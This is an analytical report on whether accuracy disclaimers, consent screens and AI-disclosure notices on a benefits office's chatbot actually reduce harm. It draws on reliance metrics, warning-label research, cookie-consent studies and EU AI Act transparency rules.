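Neither measure distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two rates to separate them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) adapted those rates for language models and added a ratio. The rates and the ratio use only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

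- Relative reliance on the AI (RLR) is how often people follow the advice when it is better than their own answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own answer when the advice is no better.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is RLR / (1 − RSR). A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often.

So 1 − RSR is the rate of overreliance and 1 − RLR is the rate of underreliance. The two papers define RSR slightly differently. Schemmer and colleagues include only cases where the person's first answer was right, while Bo and colleagues also include cases where the person and the AI gave different wrong answers.

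Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Participants who received advice without explanations accepted right advice 29.6% of the time and wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The ratio is about 1.05, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Their RSR alone, 71.9%, would have suggested good judgement, because it measures only how often they rejected wrong advice.

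A single combined score can also give the false impression that people have become better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations had much the same effect on following advice whether it was right or wrong.

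For a risk register, the useful measure is the relative risk, which is the overreliance rate with the notice divided by the rate without it. The benefits office would need this to be about 0.19. Many claimants have no first answer of their own, because they ask the chatbot to get one. For them, the office would instead count how many act on a wrong answer with and without the notice.

### When lowering reliance raises the loss

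A notice that makes people more cautious about every answer will reduce overreliance and increase underreliance. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Take only the cases where the user and the AI disagree, and let *e* be the share of them in which the AI is wrong. In those cases the user follows the bad advice with probability 1 − RSR, at a cost of c_over. In the remaining share, 1 − *e*, the user rejects good advice with probability 1 − RLR, at a cost of c_under. The expected loss per disagreement is the sum of the two:

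expected loss = *e*(1 − RSR)·c_over + (1 − *e*)(1 − RLR)·c_under

In the following invented example, either mistake costs £1,000, and the notice makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow any advice.

| | Follows right advice (RLR) | Follows wrong advice (1 − RSR) | Expected loss if *e* is 60% | Expected loss if *e* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 80% | 60% | £440 | £240 |
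| Notice | 60% | 40% | £400 | £400 |

The notice helps a little when most of the disputed advice is wrong. When errors are rare, it raises the loss by two-thirds because people reject many good answers. Yet in both cases the relative risk for overreliance is 0.67, and the appropriate reliance ratio improves from 1.33 to 1.5. A team could report success on both measures while its users lost more money.

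If acting on a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, this notice breaks even when *e* is 50%. If it did ten times as much harm, the notice would break even at about 9%. The benefits office therefore needs to know what claimants do after rejecting an answer. A claimant who phones the office loses half an hour, but one who rejects a correct "you qualify" and never claims could lose as much as someone the chatbot misled.

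The office also can't use the chatbot's overall error rate as *e*. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and claimants initially disagree with 40 of the wrong answers and 160 of the right ones. The overall error rate is 5%, but 40 of the 200 answers that claimants initially disagree with are wrong, so *e* is 20%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a more general theory of these losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and they measure mistakes by the loss they cause. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A general notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can mainly change how often people follow the AI overall. A notice that helped people recognise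 wrong answers, without making them reject more right ones, would lower the expected loss at any error rate.

### Trust, reliance and harm

Asking people whether they trust a chatbot is much easier than observing what they do with its answers. But trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, either can occur without the other. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. In their hotel-review experiment, average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale). A trust survey would therefore have missed the difference in behaviour, as people accepted 38.9% of the right advice with explanations and 29.6% without.

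Even people's own reports of how much they rely on an AI are a weak guide to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lower trust is not necessarily an improvement, because Yazan and colleagues found that trust made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong but more accurate when it was right.

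Relying on a wrong answer does not always cause harm. A claimant may act on one and lose nothing because a caseworker corrects the application. Another may reject a wrong answer but replace it with a wrong guess. Some errors also cost far more than others. Suppose that 100 claimants act on wrong answers, of whom 90 lose £10 each and ten lose £20,000 each. If a notice stops 45 of the 90 from acting, it cuts harmful reliance by 45%, which is almost what a one-level drop in likelihood implies. But the total loss falls only from £200,900 to £200,450, or by about 0.2%.

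## Warning labels and alerts whose effects have been measured

Researchers outside AI have tested warnings in web browsers, offices and cars and on cigarette packs, and found that some prevent most of the behaviour they warn against while others make no measurable difference. The benefits office can compare these results with its own register, where lowering the likelihood by two levels implied a relative risk of about 0.19, and lowering it by one level would have implied about 0.54.

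### Browser warnings

Web browser warnings are among the most effective measured. When someone tries to open a page that Google lists as spreading malicious software (malware) or stealing passwords (phishing), the browser fills the window with a warning, and the user has to leave or click through. A similar warning appears when a website can't prove its identity with a valid security certificate. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often they clicked through.

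| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Everyone in the study had already tried to open the page, and nearly all of them would presumably have reached it without a warning. The click-through rate is therefore a rough relative risk for reaching a dangerous page, even though the study had no comparison group without warnings. By that measure, three of the four malware and phishing rates are as good as the benefits office's 0.19, but Chrome's certificate warning, at 0.70, would not justify even a one-level drop. Reaching a dangerous page does not necessarily cause a loss, however, and the data came only from users who had agreed to share them.

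The certificate warnings probably did worse partly because they were so often false alarms. Google's list of dangerous sites is almost never wrong, but a certificate can fail because a harmless website is misconfigured. The browser usually can't distinguish that from an attack, so a user who ignores a certificate warning may well be right.

Some of the gap between the two browsers comes from how click-throughs were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The warning's design also contributed, because when Google's engineers later tested six other versions on Chrome users, a copy of Firefox's warning closed part of the gap.

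Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, who reported on the new design in 2015, wanted people to understand the warning better and obey it more often. Understanding did not improve, but the share of users who turned back rose from about 31% to about 58%. The new page had a prominent button leading back to safety, and the option to proceed was hidden behind a link marked "Advanced".

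An older laboratory experiment by Egelman and colleagues, summarised by Akhawe and Felt, compared warnings that interrupt the user with one that does not. The researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails. Of those who clicked a link and saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 90% gave their details to the fake site. With Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, 45% did, and with Firefox's, none did. The groups were small, but the differences between them were large.

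### Suspicious emails

A warning banner on a suspicious email can work even though it doesn't stop anyone from reading the email or clicking on a link. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports a 15-month experiment in which more than 14,000 employees of one company received simulated phishing emails during their normal work. The researchers counted clicks and dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, and found that warnings on the emails were effective. Employees also used a button to report suspicious emails, often enough for the company to detect new phishing campaigns quickly.

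Training did much worse in the same experiment. Some employees who fell for a simulated email received a lesson on the spot, a common practice known as embedded training. The training did not make them more resilient and could even make them more susceptible.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, reached a similar conclusion after a randomised trial at a large American healthcare organisation. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did not do significantly better than others. Embedded training also made little difference, and most people spent very little time on it. Witts's report on the conference presentation, *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the reduction in phishing rates at 1.7%.

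The UK toolkit classes training as limitation, but these results complicate that, because a course can fall into the category without changing what people can do. The banner had an advantage because it marked the email that needed attention, while the trained employees still had to recognise it themselves.

### Cigarette packs

Warnings are harder to make effective for cigarettes, because smokers are addicted and most already know that smoking is dangerous. In 2016, Brewer and colleagues published one of the best trials, with 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California. *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, another paper from the trial, describes the procedure. Each week for four weeks, smokers brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes. The researchers put either a picture warning on the top half of the front and back of each pack or a text warning on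 the side.

During the trial, 40% of smokers with picture warnings tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. If the bad outcome is making no attempt to quit, the relative risk is 60/66, or about 0.91. That figure reflects both adding a picture and moving the warning to a better place. The trial had no group without a warning, so it didn't measure the effect of the text itself.

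Other trials have found weaker effects. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) followed American daily smokers who were not ready to quit. After three months, graphic labels had made the packs less appealing and led people to think more about quitting, but had no effect on how many people quit or how much they smoked. Both results can be true because Brewer and colleagues did not restrict their trial to people who were unready to quit, and trying to quit is much easier than succeeding. But if a register counted thoughts about quitting as a reduction in harm, the labels would have received credit in both trials.

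Much of the wider evidence measures how people respond to warnings rather than their exposure to harm. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 studies with 33,613 participants and found that pictures generally outperformed text, but the outcomes were mostly attention, emotional reactions, attitudes and intentions. *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures* (Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) did measure physical exposure, in 100 young waterpipe smokers who each completed one 45-minute session with a warning on the device and one without. The warnings reduced both smoking behaviour and exposure to toxicants, but a single session can't show whether the effect would last.

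### Labels on news and a message to gamblers

Fact-check labels, like email banners, mark one item, and the reader can ignore them. In a 2023 review, Cameron Martel and David Rand concluded that these labels generally reduce belief in false posts and willingness to share them. The following year they combined 21 of their own experiments, with 14,133 participants. On average, labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Even among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. The sharing figures are based on what people said in surveys they would share, so the effect on real sharing could differ.

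A general warning about false news is less useful. In an online experiment published in 2020, Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that telling people to watch out for misleading articles lowered their belief in true headlines as well as false ones. An accuracy disclaimer would probably have a similar effect if it made people more cautious about every answer.

For years, the British betting industry's main safety message was "When the fun stops, stop", often with the word "fun" in the largest letters. Philip Newall and colleagues tested it in 2019 on 506 people who followed Premier League football and had bet on sport before. Participants received small sums that they could bet or keep. They bet on 41.3% of occasions with the message and 37.8% without it. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the message reduced betting. Newall and colleagues later tested the message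 in an online roulette game and again found no protective effect.

The wording could be part of the problem, because the advice is to stop only once gambling is no longer enjoyable. Someone who is still enjoying it while losing can agree with the message and keep betting.

### Driver alerts

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, like a caseworker who checks chatbot answers, supervise a machine that usually works. Autopilot controls speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. If the car detects no hands on the wheel, it displays a small icon, a short instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car adds sounds. In the last stage it slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

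Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, during which the car issued 3,858 attention reminders. Over the month, drivers responded to reminders faster, and fewer reminders escalated. But drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, so they set off more first-stage reminders. They had learned how long they could look away before the reminders escalated. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether drivers would have been even less attentive without the alerts.

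A register that tracked only response times to the alert would have recorded an improvement and missed the extra time that drivers spent looking away.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 reported Tesla crashes. It set aside about half of them, mostly because the data were insufficient or Autopilot was not to blame. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that in certain circumstances the system's controls and warnings were "insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision".

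Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023 and changed their software. The update made the alert text larger and moved it higher on the screen in two models. It also added stricter attention checks in some situations and a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

The regulator soon doubted that this was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announces a review, opened on 25 April 2024 after the agency found 20 crashes of the same types in cars that already had the new software. Its engineers also tested the cars with the cabin camera covered and could not find any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The 20 crashes alone can't show whether the update helped without the mileage driven with and without the new software, which NHTSA requested from Tesla.

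In the same letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA also asks whether Tesla had calculated a "predicted effectiveness percentage" for crashes that a new feature was meant to prevent, and if so, how. The benefits office would have trouble answering the same question about its notice.

NHTSA had published no conclusion to the review by early December 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as updated by the end of 2025. In a risk register, the mitigation would count as almost fully in place, although nobody has publicly established how many crashes it prevents.

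### Habituation

Habituation is the decline in people's response to a notice they see repeatedly. In a 2015 brain-scanning study, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further with more repetitions.

Because a single session can't show whether attention to warnings recovers, Vance, Anderson and colleagues (2018) studied people over five working days, using brain scans and eye tracking. Attention recovered somewhat between days but still declined over the week. It declined much less when the warning's appearance changed from one showing to the next.

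The team then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People who saw a standard warning became much less likely to heed it over the three weeks. Among those who saw a warning that kept changing its appearance, the decline was smaller, and most were still heeding it at the end. The experiment is better evidence for a risk register than the brain scans, because it shows a change in behaviour as well as attention.

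Cigarette warnings also lose some of their effect, though more slowly. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 study by Borland and colleagues that followed smokers in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. Both picture and text warnings became less effective, but Canada's picture warnings kept more of their effect than the UK's text warnings.

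The browser data fit this pattern but don't prove it. The most common certificate problem in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4%. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users may instead click through expired certificate warnings less often because they are surprised to see one on a site that used to work.

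GOV.UK Chat received about two questions per user after its soft launch, so users had little time to become habituated to its warning within the service. But many of them will have seen a similar line under commercial chatbots' answers. Vance and colleagues reported in 2019 that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to security warnings that look like them. A claimant might therefore already be habituated when they first see the benefits office's notice.

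### Warnings that make things worse

Labelling some items can make the others seem more reliable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper. Without labels, participants in one of their experiments said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for those with a label but rose to 36.2% for those without one.

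Labelling reduced sharing by 13.7 percentage points for each labelled headline but increased it by 6.4 points for each unlabelled one. If those effects are constant, labelling reduces sharing overall only when it covers more than 6.4/(13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%, of false headlines. This threshold is a rough guide, because other experiments have not always found the increase for unlabelled headlines. The increase matters for chatbots that flag only their doubtful answers, because a wrong answer without a flag could seem safer than it would if the chatbot flagged nothing. A permanent line under every answer avoids this problem.

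Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested a figure to them. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16.50 on average. When they earned more for high estimates and kept this secret, they suggested about $20. When they had to disclose this conflict of interest, they suggested about $24.

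Participants discounted advice from advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers may have exaggerated to compensate for the discount they expected, or may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

A language model has no such feelings about the disclaimer under its answers, but the people who run it might. A manager who believes that the disclaimer has dealt with wrong answers may approve a launch with less testing, and a residual risk score that is too low makes that easier. There is no direct evidence here that this happens with AI, but the possibility is a good reason to leave unmeasured reductions out of the risk register.

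### Five features compared

These warnings differ in five main ways: whether they mark a specific danger, appear when people make the decision, interrupt them, are rarely seen, and offer an easy safe alternative, such as a button that takes people away from a dangerous page. In the table, "yes" means that the warning has the feature, which one would expect to help.

| Warning | Specific | Timed | Interrupting | Rare | Easy safe alternative | Measured effect |
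|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, malware and phishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 77% to 93% turned back |
| Chrome certificate, 2013 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 30% turned back |
| Email banner | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Effective |
| Embedded phishing training | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1.7% reduction |
| Fact-check label | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | About 25% less sharing |
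| Picture on cigarette packs | No | No | No | No | No | Quit attempts 40%, against 34% with text |
| Gambling message | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No reduction |
| Autopilot reminder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Faster responses, more time looking away |

Specificity seems to matter most, provided that the warning is usually right. Email banners and fact-check labels don't interrupt anyone, yet both changed what people did or said they would do. The gambling message appeared as people were betting, when they could easily have kept their money, but it had no effect. Embedded training interrupted people, but only after they had made the mistake. The certificate warnings suggest that interruption and good timing can't fully make up for frequent false alarms.

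The other features still help. Egelman and colleagues halved the success of their fake emails by using a warning that interrupted people instead of a passive one. Chrome's redesign made the safe alternative more obvious and almost doubled the share of people who turned back. Vance, Anderson and colleagues slowed habituation by varying a warning's appearance. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the table because the researchers kept the setting the same and changed the warning.

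Comparing different fields is much less reliable. The table has only eight rows, some of its yes-or-no entries are debatable, and the most successful warnings have all five features, so nobody could separate the effects of each feature statistically. The outcomes also differ in how hard they are to achieve, since leaving a web page takes almost no effort and quitting smoking can take years. Some studies compared a warning with no warning, and others with an older or plainer one.

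A study's setting can also raise or lower the measured effect. In two laboratory studies of earlier certificate warnings, between 55% and 100% of people clicked through, compared with the 33% that Akhawe and Felt recorded for Firefox in ordinary use. In one of the two, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, for example because they felt safe there. In another laboratory study, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those who logged in to a bank with their own details did. Elsewhere, effects often shrink when an intervention moves from academic trials to everyday practice. A team can therefore use the table to judge which kind of warning is more promising, but can't take a number from it for the register.

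A permanent line under a chat box has none of the five features. It is the same for right and wrong answers, it is on screen whether or not the claimant is about to act, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. Claimants see it constantly, and those who doubt an answer have to find the official page and work out the rules themselves. The line most resembles the small security indicators that browsers used to rely on, such as the padlock beside a web address. Akhawe and Felt cite an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in which none of the 16 participants looked at the padlock when asked to browse normally.

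## Consent banners and terms of use

A consent screen interrupts people, unlike a permanent line under a chat box. Suppose the benefits office makes claimants press a button under the sentence "I understand this AI may be wrong" before they can use its chatbot, and it logs 10,000 presses in a month. The team could not conclude from the log that 10,000 claimants now know to be careful, though it may be tempted to record that in the register.

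### What a click proves

The team could use the log to support four different claims, but the presses are good evidence for only one of them.

| Claim | Does the log support it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The screen displayed the notice | Yes, if the button appears nowhere else | A saved copy of the screen |
| The claimant read it | No | Time spent on the screen, which at least rules out some readers |
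| The claimant understood it | No | A question that people who misunderstood would get wrong |
| The claimant behaved differently because of it | No | A comparison with claimants who did not see it |

Even the claim about display needs checking. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who found that 12.3% of 1,426 websites sent advertisers a consent signal before the user had made any choice.

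The log is no help with understanding because everyone who uses the chatbot has pressed the button. In terms of probability:

odds of understanding after a press = odds before × P(press | understood) / P(press | did not understand)

Everyone who uses the chatbot has pressed the button, whether or not they understood the warning, so a press doesn't change the odds that a user understood it. If the office expected half its users to understand the warning, it has no reason to change that estimate after 10,000 presses.

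### How many people read what they accept

Very few people open the terms they agree to. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. In an earlier version of the study (2009), they found that half of the visits to a retailer's licence lasted 29 seconds or less, although a typical licence would take eight to ten minutes to read.

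The 2009 version left out companies that made buyers click "I agree", so a compulsory click might have produced more readers. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), Marotta-Wurgler tested this by following 47,399 households on the websites of 81 software retailers. The click raised the share of shoppers who read the terms by about 0.36 percentage points, even though anyone who spent one second on the page counted as a reader.

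People also agree to terms that almost nobody would accept knowingly. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read, and half spent 14 seconds or less on them. The terms included one clause about giving up a first-born child as payment and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Both clauses were missed by 98% of participants, and 93% agreed to the terms.

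*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted. NameDrop was a simulation, and participants had read that their account could be deleted after the review, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the software shoppers read no more of the terms than the NameDrop participants did, even though they were using real websites.

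These documents are thousands of words long, whereas the benefits office's sentence has seven words. Shorter text seems to get more attention. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a study by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of 64 people ticked a box without opening the linked policy, while people who were shown the 451-word policy directly looked at it for close to a minute.

Cookie notices are closer in length to the office's screen. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. When the notice had one or two buttons, the median response time was four to five seconds, enough to read seven words. But in a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked said they did so because the notice annoyed them, and 13 mentioned habit. Of 94 respondents, 28 wrongly thought that declining cookies would keep them out of the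 website.

Many claimants may well therefore read "I understand this AI may be wrong", but the office would still have to find out whether they check the next answer. In the earlier example, that was the step between notice and avoided harm where most people dropped out.

### How layout changes the answer

The position of a button and the starting state of a checkbox strongly affect what people click, which suggests that a click often does not express a considered choice.

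Utz and colleagues showed some visitors a notice with a checkbox for each category of cookie. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, acceptance was 83.55% with ticked boxes and 0.16% with empty ones. In about three million records from 2,000 other websites, supplied by the consent-notice company Cookiebot, the corresponding rates were 98.84% and 5.59%.

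Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in their daily browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a later page, but 93.1% of their interactions stayed on the first. Blocking the website until people answered made them much less likely to ignore the pop-up but did not change how often they accepted. The sample was small and mostly young and university-educated, so the exact figures may not carry over to benefit claimants.

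Utz and colleagues showed the different notices to visitors in rotation, so the groups should have had similar views about privacy. This is fairly strong evidence that nearly all of the 30% who accepted everything on mobile did so because the boxes were already ticked. Many of them may not have cared either way about tracking, so the result does not show that they objected to it. The figure of under 0.1% also does not show that everyone else carefully decided to refuse, because people who pressed "submit" on empty boxes were going along with the default too.

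An answer is better evidence of a preference when it takes some effort to give. Of the visitors who saw pre-ticked boxes and either accepted or declined everything, 16.45% unticked every box, which is hard to explain as inattention. The benefits office's screen provides no comparable evidence, because claimants can only press the button or leave.

### Consent settings in AI products

AI companies mostly ask for consent to use data, and many assume it unless users opt out. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, describes Anthropic's 2025 policy change. Unless users opted out by 28 September, the company would train models on their chats and coding sessions and keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. OpenAI trained on chats from free and Plus accounts unless users opted out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of developers' privacy policies,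 found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta.

A setting that is on by default works like a pre-ticked box, so even if many users leave it on, that is weak evidence of what they want. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants objected particularly to sharing it without informed consent. People who rate data as sensitive may still be willing to share it, but their ratings make it harder to treat an unchanged setting as consent.

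Opting out doesn't always keep a user's data private, and it can be difficult to do. According to *Position*, pressing thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer from Anthropic's chatbot released that conversation for training even if the user had opted out. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, includes a complaint that privacy settings switched back after every major app update. Another user complained of having to send screenshots showing that an AI model held their personal information before they could opt out. These complaints can't show how common the problems are, but a team could check its own system for them.

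### Proposed changes to cookie banners in the EU

The European Commission proposed changes to the rules on cookie banners in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Article 88b would have let people set their preferences once, in the browser, and required websites to respect them. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article from its draft on 18 June 2026, and 19 organisations have asked for its return (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). Dachwitz (2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying.

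The Council agreed its full negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The wait matters because repeated asking makes acceptance even weaker evidence. If someone has a 10% chance of accepting each request through haste or a slip, the chance of at least one "yes" is 65% after ten requests. It is 27% after three, which is about as many as a four-month wait would allow in a year.

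The Council's text would also let developers train AI on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interest", a ground that many already use but whose legality is disputed. None of this is law yet. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow. A British benefits office would remain under British data protection law in any case.

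### The case for asking anyway

Defenders of consent can accept all of these findings and still want the consent screen. Utz and colleagues describe privacy law as upholding "informational self-determination", meaning people's right to decide what happens to their data. A right can be worth having even if few people use it. Most patients never ask for their medical records, for example, but would object to losing access to them. On this view, there is no reason to stop asking for consent just because few people read the screen, since a minority care about the choice.

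A user's click also has legal value. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations that rely on consent to be able to prove it, so they need some kind of log. The digital rights group EFF notes that American courts have been willing to uphold terms that users click to accept, and less willing to uphold terms that a website merely links to. A recorded click may therefore help with liability, which belongs in a separate row of the register.

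But the GDPR requires more than a click. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites in 2019 and found that only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: an explicit action, no pre-ticked options, and refusal as easy as acceptance. The benefits office would have particular trouble showing that consent was "freely given", because a claimant who needs the money may not feel able to refuse.

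Some economists have argued that a few careful readers protect everybody else. If enough buyers read the terms and reject bad ones, sellers have to offer good terms to all. Bakos and colleagues estimated that about 20% of software shoppers would need to read the terms for this to work, roughly 200 times the share they observed. It would work even less well for the benefits office, because claimants can't go elsewhere. Journalists and campaigners may still read the terms and publicise a bad one, which is a good reason to publish them but not evidence that any particular claimant knows what they say.

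The autonomy argument seems right to me for consent to data use, because a refusal can directly stop the data from being collected or used. It gives much less support to a screen warning that answers may be wrong, because the only thing a user can refuse is the service itself.

### Which risks a consent step can reduce

Suppose the benefits office wants to train a model on claimants' chats and asks their permission with "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size. Let *r* be the share of claimants who refuse and *h* the share of refusals that the system honours. Compared with using everyone's chats, the relative risk that the office uses a given claimant's chats is 1 − *rh*.

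In a cookie banner experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, participants chose "reject all" 34.1% of the time across all the layouts, and the paper cites an estimate that 7.7% of consent systems ignore the user's choice. These rough figures put *r*, the share of people who refuse, at 0.341 and *h*, the share of refusals honoured, at 0.923, which gives a relative risk of about 0.69. The reduction is large for the people who refuse, whose relative risk is 1 − *h*, or about 0.08.

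The office could do better still by leaving training off until a claimant turns it on. If claimants behaved like the German shoppers with unticked boxes, almost nobody's chats would be used to train the model, whether or not anyone read the screen. Because the protection comes from the default setting, it would count as design rather than information in the order of measures for medical devices.

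| Risk | Can a consent step reduce it? | Evidence the register needs |
|---|---|---|
| The office trains a model on the chats of people who object | Yes, if refusing stops the use of their data | Share who refuse, and a test that their chats stay out of the training data |
| A supplier keeps chats longer than claimants want | Yes, if the setting controls storage | Deletion records, and a check that updates do not reset the setting |
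| A claimant acts on a wrong answer and loses money | Not for claimants who continue to the chatbot | A comparison of what claimants do with and without the screen |

A consent screen could prevent a few wrong answers by deterring some people from using the chatbot. If 5 of every 100 claimants phoned the office instead, and the phone staff made no mistakes, the likelihood would fall from 65% to about 62%, which is still level 4.

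## Notices that content or a conversation partner is AI

An AI disclosure only informs claimants, unlike a consent screen, which gives them a choice to make. It concerns where the content came from, unlike an accuracy disclaimer, which concerns whether the content is true.

Whether a person or an AI wrote something can still be a clue to whether it is true. Suppose that 10% of the human-written posts on a social network are false, and 20% of the AI-written ones. A reader who sees an AI label should then put the chance that the post is false at 20%, though a reader who dismissed every labelled post as false would be wrong about 80% of them. But on the benefits office's chatbot, AI wrote every answer, so the label can't help a claimant tell the good answers from the bad ones.

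### Disclosure law in the EU, New York and California

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who develop AI systems, must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, audio or video. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) explains that the rules also cover AI systems and content that reach the EU from elsewhere.

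The law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties entered into force on 27 July 2026, but COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the transparency duties kept their August date. The one exception, according to another firm, Sidley, was the machine-readable mark. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*. The European Commission finalised a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show they comply with the marking and labelling duties, but it does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

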